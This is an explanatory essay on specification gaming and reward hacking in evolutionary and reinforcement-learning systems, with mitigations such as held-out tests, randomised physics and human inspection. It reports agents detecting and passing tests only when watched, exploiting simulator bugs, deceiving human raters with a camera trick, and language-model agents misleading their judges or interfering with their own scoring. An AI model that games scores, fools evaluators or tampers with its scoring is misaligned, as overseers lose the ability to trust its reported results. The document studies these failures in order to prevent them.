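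Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. This worked because there was no separate test for the organisms to recognise.

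These stories don't show how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which the score worked as intended. The editors' impression is that the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. They suggest a survey to find out how often researchers are surprised.

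### Whether gradient learning does any better

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents show that agents can learn to exploit a simulator without being trained by selection. Two teams learned by reinforcement learning and self-play in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers for finding them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the playground had no outer boundary, the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a piece of wall and ran away with it forever. The researchers then changed both the simulator, by adding outer walls, and the reward, by adding a penalty for leaving the area.

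After that, the hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over walls using ramps. Later the seekers jumped onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders also found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

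Selection and reinforcement learning have produced some of the same tricks. When Sims selected creatures for speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid bodies that simply fell over, and reinforcement learning later produced very similar bodies in a two-dimensional simulator. Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking isn't specific to one type of algorithm.

An evolutionary search for varied ways of walking produced a six-legged robot that turned over and walked on its elbows. A later search produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips with hardly any foot contact. Dharna and colleagues compare the two, treating the second as a case of reinforcement learning. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the second algorithm also stored varied behaviours and built on them, much as the evolutionary search did.

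How widely a method explores may matter more in finding exploits than whether it uses gradients. An evolution strategy playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a bug that raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. Atari games are a standard test for reinforcement learning, so many gradient-trained agents had presumably played the game without finding the bug. In the dungeon game NetHack, however, a reinforcement learning agent found an exploit that earlier methods had missed. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, and it appeared to succeed in 40% of games. It had actually stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and the scoring program counted any that looked like the Oracle.

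Selection can change things that gradient learning usually leaves fixed, such as the shape of a body or the code of a program, so it has more ways to go wrong. But gradient learning uses the reward from every step, so it may need fewer attempts to learn to repeat an accidental success. The Tartu cars that drove around the end of a stop line had learned by gradient alone.

To find out whether selection exploits flawed scores more than gradient training does, an experiment would have to run both methods many times on the same flawed scores and count the exploits. Qiu and colleagues' test of short answers comes closest. Only the gradient method gamed the score in that test, but it was too small to settle the question. For now, the evidence fits the view that the two methods are similarly prone to exploits better than the view that selection is worse.

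### Evolving populations of language-model agents

Researchers now also apply selection to agents built from language models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved agents that write software. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the Python code that gives it tools and organises its work. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

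The method starts with an archive of one agent. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems, and its fitness is the share it solves. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

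After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models are now old, so the gains are more informative than the final scores. Successful changes included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. Versions of the method that always modified the latest agent, or that used the original agent to make every change, did worse.

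Keeping weaker agents also reduced the problem of short-sighted selection. At two points in the best agent's ancestry, a new version scored below its parent, and a system that kept only the top scorer would have dropped it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, goes further by scoring an agent on its whole line of descendants. But if a flaw in the benchmark raises the descendants' scores, it also raises the ancestor's.

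Software has more ways to exploit a score than a simulated body does, because a program can sometimes affect the computer that tests it. Dharna and colleagues report that some evolving systems built on language models have misled the models judging them or interfered with their own scoring.

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, though that doesn't rule out gamed scores. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, faults in those areas could get worse as agents repeatedly modify themselves.

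The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Later work has made more of the process editable. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), even the procedure for making modifications can be modified. Preventing a system from tampering with its scoring becomes more important as the system gains the ability to change more of the process.

### Separate evaluation data

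Testing the winner on examples not used in selection catches memorised answers and lucky scores, which was the purpose of Waymo's third data set. Testing on a different benchmark is stricter than testing on more examples from the same one. Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents this way, and also replaced the language model inside them. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
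|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, which is good evidence that it had improved at programming in general. The reverse test is much less convincing, because the rise from 20.0% to 24.5% is nine more problems out of 200 and could plausibly be chance. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite both results as evidence against overfitting.

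Testing on separate data can't reveal a flaw that the data shares with the training data. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, whose experiment is in Lehman and colleagues' collection, evolved networks that were supposed to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. The highest-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the one before. Testing with new objects in the same order would not have exposed this shortcut, but randomizing the order removed it.

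The hide-and-seek researchers also tested their agents on separate tasks, such as navigation and construction. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that practice at hide-and-seek helped on several of them, but not dramatically. The tests used the same simulated world, so they could show whether a skill carried over to other tasks but not whether it would work under real physics.

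### Randomised physics

If friction, weight or motor strength varies from one trial to the next, a habit that depends on one exact value stops earning a high score. Togelius used several models of a car's movement for this reason, and the Tartu team varied grip and steering.

Randomisation doesn't prevent agents from exploiting an error that every version of the simulator shares, and designers can vary only what they suspect might be wrong. Varying the friction, for example, would probably not have stopped Cheney's soft robots from exploiting the simulator, because their cells would still have sunk into the ground between time steps.

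It can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose a car must never slide but can't detect whether the friction is 0.7 or 1.3. On the 10-metre bend from the Tartu example, it has to stay below 8.3 m/s instead of 9.9 m/s.

Designers can vary a learned simulator's predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber did this with a setting called temperature, which controls how random the imagined game is, and found that it affected which strategies their agents discovered. Another method is to train several simulators and require the agent to do well across all of them. This helps most if the simulators make different mistakes, but those trained on the same recordings may share some.

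*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes looking for the harmful errors directly. It treats training as a contest in which one player searches for the policy π with the largest gap between

V_π(M) and V_π(M̂)

where V_π(M) is the policy's value in the real world and V_π(M̂) is the value the simulator predicts. The other player adjusts the simulator to close the gap. This concentrates on errors that an agent could exploit, but it needs some information about how policies perform in the real world, which is often what the designer lacks.

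### Several measures

A second measure can block a trick that satisfies the first. Peter Bentley evolved table designs using separate measures, including whether the top was flat, whether the table stayed upright under a weight and whether it was light enough to carry. One of the designs was built and stayed in use for nearly two decades.

A score that combines several measures can still be gamed. Bird and Layzell evolved a real electronic circuit to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They rewarded circuits for producing any signal, getting close to the right frequency and keeping that frequency steady. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

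The scoring system sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. All three measures used the same brief sample, so one trick could satisfy them all. Bentley's measures tested different physical properties, which are harder to fake together.

### Human inspection

People found many of these exploits by watching the agents. In one set of StarCraft II experiments, the agents ran outside the area in which the learning program controlled them, and the game's own competent software took over and fought for them. Because the reward rose during training, the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly.

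It is easy to miss a rare fault when watching an agent's trials. If an agent misbehaves in one trial out of 1,000, someone who watches 100 has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Inspection becomes less reliable when the inspector's opinion is also the reward. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people compared pairs of short videos and chose the one in which a robot claw came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera would probably have helped too, although fixed cameras would still leave some things out of sight.

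### Transfer to the real world

A real trial avoids the simulator's errors, but it tests an agent only under the conditions of that trial. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it relied on peculiarities of that chip. When Thompson switched off parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because those parts had been affecting the rest electromagnetically. Testing on several chips at several temperatures would have exposed both dependencies sooner.

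An agent can also succeed in reality while causing harm that nobody measured. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds in the real machine, which the physicists who ran it had doubted was possible. But it used coils intended for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team not to use the method again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.
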